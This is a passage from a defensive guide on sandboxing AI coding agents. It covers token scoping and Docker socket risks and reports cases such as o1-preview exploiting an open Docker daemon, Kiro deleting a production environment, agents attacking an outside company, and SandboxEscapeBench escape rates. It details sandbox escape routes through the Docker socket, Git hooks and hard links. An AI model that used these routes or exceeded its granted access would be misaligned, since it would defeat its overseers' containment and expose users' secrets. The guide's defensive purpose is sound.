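The review rule works only if GitHub can distinguish the agent from the person approving its work. If the agent uses the developer's personal token, GitHub attributes its actions to her. The agent could approve a colleague's pull request in her name, so the team might not get the one human approval it requires. If the agent uses a GitHub App instead, its work appears under the app's name and the developer can review it under her own. Requiring approval from a named code owner adds protection, as long as the agent doesn't have that person's token.

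Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) argues that most coding agents lack this separation. An agent usually runs with all of the user's permissions, so a company can't set stricter limits for the agent or log its actions separately. Docker's example is an outage at AWS in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, working with an engineer's operator-level access, deleted and rebuilt the production environment of a cost-tracking service. The service was down for 13 hours in one region. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Even if that is right, the outage is a reason to give the agent a narrower role.

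Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. An agent investigating a bug could use the reading identity for most of the day and get write access only when it's ready to push. They also prefer having each user grant permissions over using a shared administrator token.

Kenney and colleagues summarise 2025 guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, which recommends minimum scopes and running an agent's tools "in the user's context". In a service with many users, this prevents an agent answering one person from using another person's access. A developer's permissions should be the upper limit for her own agent, since a task such as fixing one test requires far fewer. OWASP also warns about long-lived tokens in its separate list of risks for the Model Context Protocol. Kenney and colleagues also cite the zero-trust architecture from NIST,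 the US standards agency, to support authorising each action independently of what the model writes.

### Spending caps, revocation and logs

A provider key gives access to a service that charges for use, so a thief can run up a large bill without touching any data. Docker recommends a spending cap on every API key an agent can reach. With a cap of $50 a month, a stolen key can cost at most about $50 before the provider refuses requests. The developer should check that the limit blocks requests, because some budget settings only send a warning. She should also give the agent a separate key with its own cap. Otherwise a runaway agent could use up the budget and cut off her live application.

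Revocation depends on someone noticing a problem, and nobody could have revoked the PocketOS token within nine seconds. Revocation works better against a thief who keeps a copied token for later. GitHub users can delete their own tokens, and someone who finds another person's leaked token can ask GitHub to revoke it.

When a developer deletes a token, GitHub also deletes any deploy key (an SSH key for one repository) created with it, but any malicious change to the code remains. The developer should therefore also check what the token was used for.

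A record of when a token was used can help reveal misuse. GitHub's *Personal access tokens* explains that organisations can approve or deny requests for fine-grained tokens and see each one's permissions, expiry date and last use. If an agent finished its job a month ago, a recent use of its token is suspicious. Giving each agent its own token also makes it easier to trace a strange entry to a particular agent, rather than to a group sharing one token.

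To avoid storing secrets, Kenney and colleagues recommend removing login headers and any keys in web addresses before saving these logs. The logs should keep the name of the connection, whether the request was allowed, and an identifier that links related events.

### The cost of narrow tokens

Narrow tokens take time to set up, so busy developers may go back to broad ones. GitHub lists dozens of permissions, and a post on the Japanese developer site Zenn, *GitHubのPersonal Access Token(PAT)のパーミッションが細かすぎる* ("GitHub's personal access token permissions are too fine-grained"), complains that they take too long to read. The post's solution is to grant access to the code alone and add other permissions when needed, which is fairly close to what security teams recommend.

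Other cases support the objection better. Abdelwahab says the easiest path through Railway's set-up led to an account-wide token. The CCBR guide tells readers to select all repositories. These examples show how people end up with broad access, but not how often this happens or how many of them tried narrower access first.

Developers can't use GitHub's fine-grained tokens to contribute to public repositories where they aren't members, or to access repositories as outside collaborators. GitHub says it is working on these gaps, but for now an agent helping with someone else's open-source project may need a classic token, which reaches all of the developer's own repositories. To avoid giving the agent that access, the developer can create a separate GitHub account with no private repositories and use a classic token from that account, or let the agent prepare the change and then submit it herself.

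Creating a token by hand for every task doesn't scale either. GitHub allows each user 50 fine-grained tokens and suggests a GitHub App for anyone who needs more. An app takes longer to set up, but a program can then request a one-hour token for each task, with permissions chosen from a short list the team has agreed on. That setup is worthwhile for a team that uses agents every day. For occasional use, a link that pre-fills the token form with the right permissions and a one-day expiry is enough, and the developer only has to pick the repository.

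## What Docker access lets an agent reach

A token limited to one repository protects little if the agent can find one with broader access elsewhere on the machine. An agent that controls the host's Docker daemon can usually find one, because it can request a container with the host's files attached. Those files tend to include the keys that the developer filtered out of the agent's environment. Attaching host folders to containers is an ordinary Docker feature, so the agent doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

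### Why developers give agents Docker

Developers often let an agent use Docker as a result of trying to protect secrets. They want the tests to use a temporary database instead of a real one, and the easiest way to provide it is to start it in a container.

Larger projects need several services at once, such as a web server, a database and a message queue. Docker Compose starts them together from one file. An agent that can't start them can't check whether its fix works in the complete application. Other tasks are entirely container work. *FDE-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can turn a written specification into working container images, groups of services and health checks.

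None of these jobs requires files from outside the project. The extra access comes with the Docker socket, which normally gives a program all the daemon's functions or none. Plugins can restrict individual requests, but akitaonrails, who develops ai-jail, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, reports seeing only a handful of setups that use them (*AI-Jail*, 2026).

### Four forms of access

"Docker access" can mean several things, and they differ in how much of the machine they expose.

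| Form of access | What an agent that controls the daemon can reach |
|---|---|
| The host's Docker socket | All files on the host and every container there |
| A daemon that accepts requests over the network | The same, on whichever machine runs the daemon |
| A privileged container with its own daemon | The containers it starts, and the host if it gets out of the privileged container |
| A daemon in a separate virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, and any host folders shared with it |

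An agent gets the host's Docker socket if someone passes it into the sandbox, or if the agent runs without a sandbox under the developer's account. On Linux, developers often add their accounts to the `docker` group so they can use Docker without an administrator's password. Tenable's *1.6 Only allow trusted users to control Docker daemon*, an item from an older security checklist, equates membership of that group with full root access. An agent running under the developer's account has the same group memberships, so it may have root access as soon as it starts.

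The daemon can also listen on a network address. Early versions did so by default, on an address that only programs on the same machine could use. According to Docker's security documentation, version 0.5.2 replaced this with the socket because a malicious web page could make the user's browser send requests to the daemon. A daemon set to listen on the network now will not start without encryption and certificates. A firewall that blocks other computers may still leave the address open to containers on the same host, and an agent is likely to be running in one.

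Docker Desktop, the company's application for personal computers, had a flaw of this kind in August 2025. According to GCVE's *GHSA-4xcq-3fjf-xfqw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, a container could send commands to the daemon even if the user had left the network option off. The container could then control other containers and, on some Windows machines, attach the host's drive.

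The third form, often called Docker-in-Docker, gives the agent a container with a second daemon inside it. The agent controls that daemon but can't reach the host's socket. The inner daemon needs powers that Docker normally withholds from containers, so people usually run it in a privileged container. *FDE-Bench* uses this arrangement, which its documentation says is meant to stop accidental and opportunistic access, but not a hostile model that attacks the kernel. The benchmark contains no real credentials, and its agents can reach only a logged proxy that permits software downloads. A model that broke out would therefore find little worth stealing, unlike on most developers' laptops.

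A Docker daemon in a virtual machine has root access only to that virtual machine, so what an agent can reach on the host depends on what the host shares. Docker Desktop on a Mac works this way. The agent can't become root on the Mac, but Docker Desktop can share the user's home folder, where most of the developer's secrets are. Copying files out also carries some risk. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw that let a malicious container or Docker sandbox overwrite files on the host when the user copied files out of it.

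### The daemon as a confused deputy

When an ordinary program opens a file, the kernel compares the file's permissions with the account running the program. A request to the Docker daemon goes through different checks:

1. The caller opens the Docker socket, and the kernel checks only whether it may use the socket.
2. The caller names an image, any host folders to attach and any extra privileges for the container.
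3. The daemon attaches the folders with its own root permissions. It doesn't check whether the caller could have opened them itself.
4. The program in the container normally runs as root, and the kernel treats this as the host's root account.

An administrator can map root inside containers to an unprivileged account on the host. Docker has supported this since version 1.10 but leaves it off by default. Without it, anyone with Docker access can mount the host's entire filesystem in a container and change anything in it. Docker therefore advises that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon".

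The same documentation calls containers "quite secure" by default. Unless told otherwise, Docker withholds most of root's powers from a container, including the power to load code into the kernel or attach file systems. This protects the host from a program that someone else has put in a container, but not from the caller who requested the container, because the caller can ask for one without the restrictions.

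This makes the daemon a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's account. The daemon can read every file on the host, and a caller can reach any of those files by naming the folder that contains it.

The Docker daemon treats every caller as an administrator, and this behavior is documented. That is reasonable when every caller is one, but it becomes a problem when somebody gives the socket to a program they wouldn't trust with root, such as an agent that reads bug reports from strangers. A request can then pass from a stranger with no access, through an agent with the developer's access, to a daemon with root.

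Docker similarly warns that a web server that starts containers for its users must check the details of each request carefully, or a malicious user could make it create any container. An agent's requests are harder to check because the agent writes the whole request instead of filling in a few fields on a form.

The user mdindoffer suggested a remedy close to Hardy's for ai-jail. A filter in front of the socket would attach only folders the agent could already write to. akitaonrails is considering it for a later version.

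### Sandbox limits that don't reach the container

ai-jail had several layers of protection for files. It gave the agent an empty home folder, hid chosen paths and had the kernel enforce further rules. akitaonrails explains that all of these kept working and none of them mattered, since the daemon could read the same files from outside the sandbox.

Limits on network traffic have the same gap. Each container gets its own network connection, and the daemon downloads images over the host's. Even if the developer's sandbox lets commands contact only a few domains, a container started through the host's daemon may be able to contact any server unless she also filters the containers' traffic. For a local assistant, that can remove the most practical defence against theft.

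Approval prompts don't help much if the developer has pre-approved every `docker` command to avoid being asked. A command that starts a test database and one that gives a container the host's whole file tree both begin with `docker` and differ in the arguments that follow.

### From host files to secrets

Suppose the developer has set up the allowlist for her task, so the agent's commands no longer receive `OPENAI_API_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `PGPASSWORD`. Each value came from somewhere on the host. The provider key is probably in her shell's start-up file and the database password in `.env`. An old shell snapshot or transcript may hold other copies.

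An agent with access to the host's Docker socket could read all of these through a container. A rule that stops the agent from opening `.env` wouldn't apply, because the program reading the file would be started by the Docker daemon. Root on the host can also inspect running processes, so even a key that exists only in the harness's memory isn't safe.

An agent with access to the Docker socket can probably read the environment variables of every container the daemon runs, including any secrets in them. Whoever starts a container passes its variables to the daemon, and How-To Geek notes that control of the daemon gives access to all the containers it runs. If a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test while another client's application is running in the background with a live payment key, the agent could obtain that key.

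Credential proxies have a similar weakness. The deployment in *Caging the Agents* keeps the Anthropic key in a second container beside the agent. This protects the key only if the agent can't control the daemon that runs both containers. If the proxy runs elsewhere on the host, an agent that controls the daemon could change the proxy's settings file.

The outside service still enforces each token's own limits. But to work out what the agent can do, the developer has to consider every credential on the machine, including any she has forgotten, and not just the one token she gave it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in an unrelated file, and Docker access greatly increases the number of files an agent can search.

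A recent flaw in Docker Desktop let a single request give a container both Docker access and credentials. The optional Enhanced Container Isolation feature is supposed to control whether containers can get the daemon's socket, but according to GCVE's *GHSA-3f9v-226v-2qc9* (2026), it failed to check one way of requesting the socket. The resulting container had full access to the daemon and received the user's logins for container registries, the services that store and distribute images. If those logins allow publishing, a thief could release altered images under the developer's name.

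akitaonrails points out that some Docker alternatives run under the user's account, so an agent that controls one gains the user's privileges rather than root's. That protects the operating system and other people's accounts, which is useful on a shared server. On a laptop with one user, the agent could still read her SSH keys, because that doesn't require root access.

### Defaults in ai-jail and three coding tools

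Until July 2026, ai-jail passed the host's Docker socket into the sandbox whenever it found one, without a warning at launch. akitaonrails had described this in the project's documentation as a usability choice, since agents often need to start a test database. On 25 July mdindoffer reported the behaviour as a sandbox escape, and akitaonrails released a new version the same day. Docker is now off unless the user asks for it, and ai-jail warns at launch that turning it on amounts to giving the agent root on the host.

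akitaonrails had known for years that the socket was dangerous but came to see the old default as a design mistake. The new default helps users who never needed Docker, and it tells the others what they are granting. It doesn't reduce what an agent can reach once Docker is on, and akitaonrails still turns it on for a few projects.

Five days earlier, Lisichkin (2026) had reported in *One Docker socket to rule them all* that agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could get outside their sandboxes through Docker Desktop. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. OpenAI classed the issue as informational because users have to allow access to the socket, and the Gemini CLI team considered it already covered by its documentation. The US government's vulnerability database later recorded the Cursor flaw in *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (NVD, 2026), which gives it a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 and says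 it exposed the user's home folder on Macs without an additional permission prompt.

The Gemini CLI team's answer is the least convincing of the three. ai-jail's documentation also covered its risk, but its developer decided that wasn't enough. People turn on a sandbox because they expect it to confine the agent, and many won't read the documentation closely enough to learn about an exception. OpenAI has a better case, because Codex's commands run without network access by default. But the proxy that restricts local sockets is a separate setting, so a developer who turns on network access should check that the proxy is also on.

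### The exposed Docker API in OpenAI's 2024 test

An agent may also find Docker access that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, describes a test of an early version of o1-preview, before its safety training was complete. The task came from a hacking contest in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text, called a flag. The program was supposed to run in a container on another machine, but a bug stopped the container from starting.

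The model couldn't connect, so it scanned the test network and found a Docker daemon that a configuration mistake had left open. It used the daemon to list the containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a modified copy that printed the flag, and read the flag from the copy's log.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model. Its test systems didn't rely on Docker for security, and OpenAI says they remained secure. It also wrote that the example reflects key elements of power seeking, because the model gathered more resources when it couldn't reach its goal in the intended way.

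Both descriptions fit. No attacker was involved, and the model had been instructed to find the flag by breaking into something. It also used a daemon that nobody had told it to use, as a coding agent might if it couldn't start a test database. OpenAI chose this example from many attempts because it was noteworthy, so it doesn't show how often models do this. The model is two years old, and newer ones are much better at this kind of work.

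### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can get out of containers with known weaknesses. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), built a set of 18 tasks called SandboxEscapeBench. In each task, the model works in a container inside a virtual machine and succeeds if it submits the text of a flag stored in the virtual machine, outside the container. The test is safe to run because a model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

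The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and should escape, but they don't tell it which weakness they planted. The model has a shell and, in most tasks, root access within the container. Six tasks involve the kernel, eight involve the software that runs containers or its settings, and four involve Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers.

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional would need. Two others rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for a task were never more than two points apart. Only three tasks got the lowest rating, for an estimated time of under ten minutes. These tasks give the model a privileged container, the Docker socket, or write access to a folder of host settings. The first two are forms of access that developers grant deliberately.

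The first round covered nine models, with five runs per model on each task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (units of text, each about three-quarters of a word) per run. The larger models did well on tasks at levels 1 and 2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, where tasks require several steps or knowledge of a specific flaw. No model solved any task at level 4 or 5.

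The overall figures suggest that Opus 4.5 succeeded in all or nearly all of its runs on the easy tasks, those at levels 1 and 2. It succeeded in 49% of its 90 runs, or about 44. Of those successes, 14 were at level 3, where it succeeded in 40% of 35 runs across seven tasks, and none were at higher levels. The remaining 30 or so match the number of runs at levels 1 and 2. Elsewhere the paper gives Opus 4.5 an overall rate of 56%, without explaining the difference.

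The zeros at levels 4 and 5 don't rule out occasional success, because each model had only 25 runs there. A model with an 11% chance of success on each run would still fail all 25 about one time in twenty (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Some models also score low partly because they give up or refuse. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, while the older GPT-5 succeeded in 50%. GPT-5.2 stopped before it ran out of budget in 92% of its failures. In almost half of its runs, it wrote something that looked like a refusal, often asking for proof that the test was authorised. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they can't confirm this. If GPT-5.2 is more likely to give up or refuse, that would explain at least part of the gap.

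Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford hundreds of attempts.

Models also solved tasks in four ways the researchers hadn't planned. Two used publicly known default logins that the virtual machine software had left in place. An agent can therefore use a forgotten credential to escape a sandbox, as well as steal credentials once outside.

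### Later models and the token budget

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* summarised the first results on 23 March 2026 and reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two weeks later. Marchand and colleagues report in an updated version of their paper that the model solved every task at least once in five runs.

Mythos Preview still failed in 14 of its 90 runs, a success rate of 84%. In all 14, the model had crashed the container or the virtual machine while trying to exploit a weakness and couldn't continue. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in 30 to 32 runs, so they succeeded about two-thirds of the time. The researchers count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in a real system. Even a failed attempt could take down a developer's services.

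The newer models had budgets of 100 million tokens, 40 times as large as in the first round. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the extra budget, but the overall rates don't show how much. The public version of the benchmark has also become too easy to measure further progress among the strongest models. AISI keeps a separate, private set of tasks.

### Planted weaknesses and maintained systems

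The chance that an agent escapes from a real machine depends on several things at once:

P(escape) = P(a weakness exists) × P(the agent tries) × P(it succeeds) × P(nobody stops it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. SandboxEscapeBench measures the third. Marchand and colleagues planted a weakness in every task, told the models to escape and ran no monitoring, so the other three probabilities are at or near 1. The researchers warn against reading the results as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended system.

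For most of the harder tasks, the first probability should be low on a well-maintained machine, because the catalogued software flaws in the benchmark date from 2016 to 2024 and current updates fix them. So a score of 84% doesn't mean an agent has an 84% chance of escaping an up-to-date container with ordinary settings.

The Docker socket is different because updates can't remove the weakness. The developer creates it by passing the socket to the agent, so the first probability becomes 1. The benchmark's results on its easiest tasks then apply fairly directly, so a capable model could almost certainly use the socket to reach the host if it tried.

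Whether an agent would try is harder to measure. AISI says that models can reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so". An attacker can supply the prompt by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Evidence about what agents do without an attacker comes mostly from single cases. o1-preview used the open daemon without being told to, but it was in a hacking contest. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a much more serious case in July 2026, when agents under evaluation attacked an outside company. The agents ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products, and the main model was a research prototype. Neither case shows what a coding agent would do when a test keeps failing.

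*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks, including SandboxEscapeBench. RedCode, another of the six, is more about what agents are willing to do. It tested 19 models on more than 4,000 cases and found that agents rejected risky operations on the computer more readily than code with subtle faults. A request for a container with a host folder attached might not look risky to a model, since developers make such requests every day.

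Newer results also give less reason to rely on updates. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security work, escaped from a standard virtual machine three times when told to, even after the company's researcher had updated the software. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such a model. The report covers one researcher's machine and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would escape. The model also worked for hours and had to find flaws that the updates hadn't fixed, whereas an agent with the host's Docker socket only needs to send a request that the daemon is designed to accept.

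## Giving an agent Docker without giving it the host

The safest option is to give the agent no Docker access, and many tasks that seem to need it can be done without it. The agent in the example needs a PostgreSQL server for its tests but not the ability to create containers, so the developer can start the database herself and give the agent only the address.

### Doing without Docker

She can start the container from an ordinary terminal before the session and let the sandbox connect to that one port. If a test corrupts the data, she restarts the container. Another option is to install the services directly. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's cloud sessions, where PostgreSQL and Redis, a data store often used for caching, come preinstalled and the agent starts each with a single command. Both options suit projects whose services rarely change, because somebody has to start any new service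 a task adds, such as a message queue.

An agent can have a remote service build its container images. The agent pushes its branch, a build server produces the image, and the agent reads the log. This keeps the Docker daemon off the machine that holds the developer's files, but after each mistake the agent has to push again and wait for another build. The server also runs build instructions that the agent wrote, so the build job shouldn't have the login for publishing images until someone has reviewed those instructions.

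Buildah and Kaniko, both recommended by akitaonrails, build images without a privileged daemon or a socket. Google archived the original Kaniko repository in 2025, so Buildah is the safer choice for a new project. Buildah runs as an ordinary command, so it and any install scripts it runs stay inside the agent's sandbox.

An image builder can't check that several containers work together. It also can't run tests that use Testcontainers, a library that starts containers from test code. For those jobs the agent needs a daemon, and the developer has to choose which one.

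### Filtering requests to the host's daemon

A socket filter is a program that sits between the agent and the host's Docker socket and forwards only permitted requests. akitaonrails names two open-source filters, one from wollomatic and one from Tecnativa. Both allow only read requests by default, and the user permits any other types. The agent still shares the host's kernel and uses the host's root daemon, so one bad request that gets past the filter can give the agent control of the whole machine.

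Filters work best for narrow jobs such as fetching a container's log. Even read-only access can expose secrets, because the daemon's description of a container includes its environment variables.

Creating containers is much harder to filter, because the danger lies in the options. A filter that lets the agent create containers has to check at least these:

- host folders, including any attached indirectly through a named volume
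- privileged mode and each extra power of root
- access to hardware devices, such as the host's disk
- sharing of the host's process list, network or user accounts
- settings that turn off Docker's default security profiles
- volumes that belong to other containers

The filter also has to check requests to run a command in an existing container, because the command gets whatever access that container has. Docker adds options over time, so a filter that blocks a list of dangerous ones goes out of date. A filter that rejects every option it doesn't recognise is safer, but it will break more tools.

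Even a correct rule can fail if the program enforcing it doesn't receive the whole request. Docker's daemon can send each request to an authorization plugin, a separate program that approves or denies it. In July 2024 Docker disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-41110, that let a caller make the daemon send the plugin a request without its body. The body contains the container's options, so a plugin could approve a container without checking them. Docker had fixed the same flaw in January 2019 but left the fix out of later versions.

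Withholding Docker's interface from the agent is easier than filtering its requests. A small program can offer the agent three operations: start the test database, stop it and read its log. The agent chooses the operation but can't set any of the container's options, so there is nothing to filter. The developer has to extend the program for each new service, and tools that expect the full Docker interface won't work with it.

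### Remapping root

Docker can map root in a container to an ordinary account on the host, but this is off by default. When it is on, a malicious program that runs as root in the container and breaks out has only that account's permissions. The mapping relies on user namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own set of user IDs.

ivision's *most important container security setting* compares Docker's advice with that of LXC, another container system. Docker advises running the program in the container as an ordinary user first, and using a user namespace if that isn't possible. LXC puts the user namespace first.

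Remapping does much less against an agent that can reach the socket, because the daemon still runs as root on the host's kernel and Docker lets the caller turn remapping off for an individual container. akitaonrails recommends remapping where a rootless daemon isn't possible, and estimates an afternoon of testing because some images and stored files depend on real root. That testing is worthwhile on a server that runs other people's images, but the host's socket still isn't safe to give to an agent unless a filter blocks requests to turn remapping off.

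### Rootless daemons and Podman

A rootless Docker daemon runs under an ordinary account instead of root. To keep it away from her own keys, the developer can run both the agent and its daemon under a separate account with no secrets in its home folder. NVIDIA also recommends running agent tools as their own user where possible. With this setup, a hijacked agent could still reach that account's files and anything every user on the machine can read. It would also share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose the rest of the machine.

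akitaonrails lists the costs. Rootless networking is slower, blocks `ping` by default and can show the wrong source address for a connection. Images that assume root may need changes, as may the ownership of files they store.

Podman, a Docker alternative, is rootless by default and has no central daemon. A container that an agent starts with Podman is a child process of the agent's own command, so it should inherit the sandbox's limits, unlike a container started by the Docker daemon. But a strict sandbox may stop Podman from creating the container at all.

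Podman also offers a socket that imitates Docker's for tools that need one. If a process outside the sandbox handles those requests, the new containers again run outside the sandbox's limits. The imitation is also imperfect, and akitaonrails reports trouble with Testcontainers and some code editor plugins, and says migrations to Podman usually get stuck on complicated Compose files.

### gVisor

In all of these arrangements, programs in containers send their requests directly to the host's kernel. MITRE's *MID 015*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, explains that containers generally isolate less well than virtual machines because an operating system's kernel usually exposes more to attack than a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

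gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When a program in the container opens a file, gVisor handles the request and makes a much smaller range of requests to the host's kernel. Flaws in rarely used parts of Linux become harder to reach. But gVisor has to reimplement Linux's behaviour, so some programs fail or run more slowly. NVIDIA prefers it to sandboxes that fully share the host's kernel but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualization.

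gVisor protects the kernel, but it doesn't determine which daemon the agent controls. If the developer runs the agent under gVisor and passes in the host's socket, the host's daemon will still attach any folder the agent names. The agent needs its own daemon inside the gVisor sandbox, or no daemon.

### A private daemon in a virtual machine

A virtual machine can run its own kernel and Docker daemon. The agent can then be root, start privileged containers and use Compose normally inside it, but can reach the host only by exploiting the hypervisor or misusing something the developer has shared. A microVM works the same way as a full virtual machine but emulates less hardware and usually starts faster.

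This arrangement also stops new containers from bypassing the agent's network limits. Their traffic has to leave through the virtual machine, so an egress filter outside the machine covers them too.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents in August 2026. It tells organisations to always run agents in a robust sandbox and to be able to halt them immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. DIGIT reports that the NCSC grades isolation from none, where an agent runs alongside other work, to dedicated hardware. A virtual machine on a laptop is in between. A separate computer with nothing valuable on it makes sense for a model like GPT 5.6-Cyber, which escaped from an up-to-date virtual machine.

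According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also advises separating the agent's execution from the service that runs the model and from supporting infrastructure where possible. For a coding agent, this is a reason to keep the credential proxy outside the virtual machine where the agent runs commands.

### One task in Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes put a private daemon in each agent's microVM, using the hypervisor support in macOS, Windows or Linux, as Docker explains. Suppose the developer uses clone mode. Based on Docker's description, the task then goes like this:

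1. Docker attaches her repository to the microVM as read-only, and the agent gets its own clone inside.
2. The agent starts the application with Compose. The private daemon downloads the images and creates the containers.
3. The agent runs the tests, fixes the code and commits the change to its clone.
4. The developer fetches the commit through a Git connection that Docker has added to her repository. Nothing changes in her own files yet.
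5. She reviews the commit and merges it.
6. She removes the sandbox, which deletes the microVM with its containers and images.

The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM, but it can't use them to change her repository or reach the host's daemon.

Each sandbox also keeps its own copy of every image, so five sandboxes using the same 2-gigabyte image take up 10 gigabytes. Docker calls this "Wasteful. Worth it." Docker's *Why MicroVMs* goes further and claims there is no trade-off, which the duplicated storage seems to contradict.

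The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial by one of its software teams, which calls its recommendations provisional. The team starts every sandbox on a network profile called Balanced, which permits common development services and blocks everything else. Projects that need other domains list them in a file kept with the code, so colleagues see each addition when they review changes. An agent that can edit the repository can also edit this file, so colleagues have to review the changes before anyone starts a sandbox from the new version.

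### Ways around the microVM

Docker lists several ways an agent can affect the host without breaking out of the microVM. The most important is the shared workspace. By default, `sbx run`, which starts a sandbox, gives the agent write access to the current folder on the host.

That folder can contain files that her computer later runs automatically, such as Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs when someone commits or pushes. If a stranger uses a bug report to trick the agent into adding a hook, the hook will run on the host the next time the developer commits from an ordinary terminal. It runs under her account, so it can read every key she has. Git hooks don't appear in `git diff`, the usual command for reviewing changes. Build files, editor settings and the agent's own settings can also start programs.

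Clone mode keeps new hooks out of her repository, because fetching a commit doesn't copy them. The commit can still contain a malicious build file, so she has to review it before she builds the project. Docker recommends treating files changed in a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

Hard links are a less obvious way for a shared workspace to expose files outside it. A hard link is a second name for the same file. If a file in the workspace also has a name outside it, the agent can read and change that file through the workspace, because Docker's access rules depend only on the path the agent used.

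Tool servers can undo the isolation of the Docker daemon. Local Model Context Protocol servers run on the host, outside the microVM, and any containers they start run on the host's Docker. A developer who adds a local Docker tool may therefore restore the agent's access to the host's Docker, which the microVM was meant to block. Docker advises treating these servers as trusted parts of the host.

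Sandboxes can also affect each other through a shared folder of agent skills, because an agent with write access can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox later follows. Docker's documentation describes the folder's default access as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so the developer should set the access herself or opt out of sharing the folder. A program in the sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard, which is dangerous if she pastes it into a terminal without reading it.

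The default list of permitted domains is also broad. It includes every address under `googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides its AI models, such as storage an attacker could rent. Docker suggests removing the entries a project doesn't need.

### Docker in Claude Code's cloud sessions

Claude Code's cloud sessions run on Anthropic's computers, so the developer's laptop isn't the host. Each session gets a fresh virtual machine with Docker and Compose installed. The machine has about 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. Anthropic says tasks that need much more memory may stop, and recommends running them on the user's own hardware.

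The session starts from a new clone of the repository, so it doesn't include a `.env` file that the developer never committed. In Docker's clone mode, however, the agent can read that file from the original folder. Any secrets she has committed are present in both.

Anthropic saves the machine's disk before the agent starts work, so the agent's changes don't carry over to other sessions. Later sessions reuse the saved disk and don't have to download large images again, but they also get any malicious package that the setup script installed. Changing the script forces it to run again, so the developer can remove a bad package without waiting for the saved disk to expire.

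The network setting has four levels; the lowest is None and the highest allows any domain. Even at None, GitHub operations still work because they use a separate proxy, and Claude Code can still connect to the model. Tool connectors also bypass the domain list, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. A developer who wants an isolated session therefore has to choose None, remove unneeded connectors and limit the attached repositories.

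### Patches, privileges and disposal

Updates matter most in setups that share the host's kernel. With a local virtual machine, the developer has to update both her own system and the sandbox software, because updating only the kernel inside the virtual machine doesn't fix a flaw in the hypervisor.

Linux divides root's powers into separate units called capabilities, and an administrator can drop the ones a container doesn't need. Dropping them is worth doing when the agent runs in a container without access to a Docker daemon. It does little to confine an agent that controls a daemon inside a microVM, because the agent can request a new container with those capabilities restored. In that case, Docker relies on the hypervisor for isolation.

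Read-only mounts prevent changes to shared files. The Cambridge team gives the example of a folder of shared libraries, which an agent may need to read but has no reason to edit. NVIDIA says the agent must never be able to modify its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA treats limits on outbound network traffic as mandatory. It also recommends restricting which servers a program can use to look up domain names, since an attacker can hide stolen data in those names. NVIDIA says any exception the user approves should apply only once. A later attack could exploit a permanent exception granted for a legitimate download.

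Old sandboxes collect source code, login tokens and transcripts from earlier tasks. Docker keeps these through stops and restarts until the developer removes the sandbox. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the existing one on a schedule, for example weekly. Deleting a sandbox doesn't remove a hook from a shared folder or revoke a token the agent has copied elsewhere, so the developer has to do both separately.

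### Choosing an arrangement

If the agent needs only a test database, the simplest option is for the developer to start the database herself. If the agent has to run Compose or build and test its own images, a microVM in clone mode gives it a full Docker daemon with the fewest routes back to the host. A cloud session is a good alternative when the project fits within the session's limits and can leave the developer's machine.

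Speed is seldom a good reason to choose weaker isolation. Firecracker, a widely used microVM program, starts a virtual machine in 125 milliseconds with under 5 megabytes of overhead. Docker cautions that its own sandboxes have different overhead. NVIDIA says virtualization overhead is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Firecracker's start time is the only measurement in the table, and the other speed entries describe likely effects.

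| Arrangement | Compatibility | Speed | What remains exposed | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Docker access | Fixed services and image builds | Remote builds add waiting | Whatever the agent's sandbox already exposes | Test databases, writing images |
| Filtered host socket | Only the requests the filter permits | Close to ordinary Docker | The whole host, if the filter misses an option | Reading logs, starting fixed containers |
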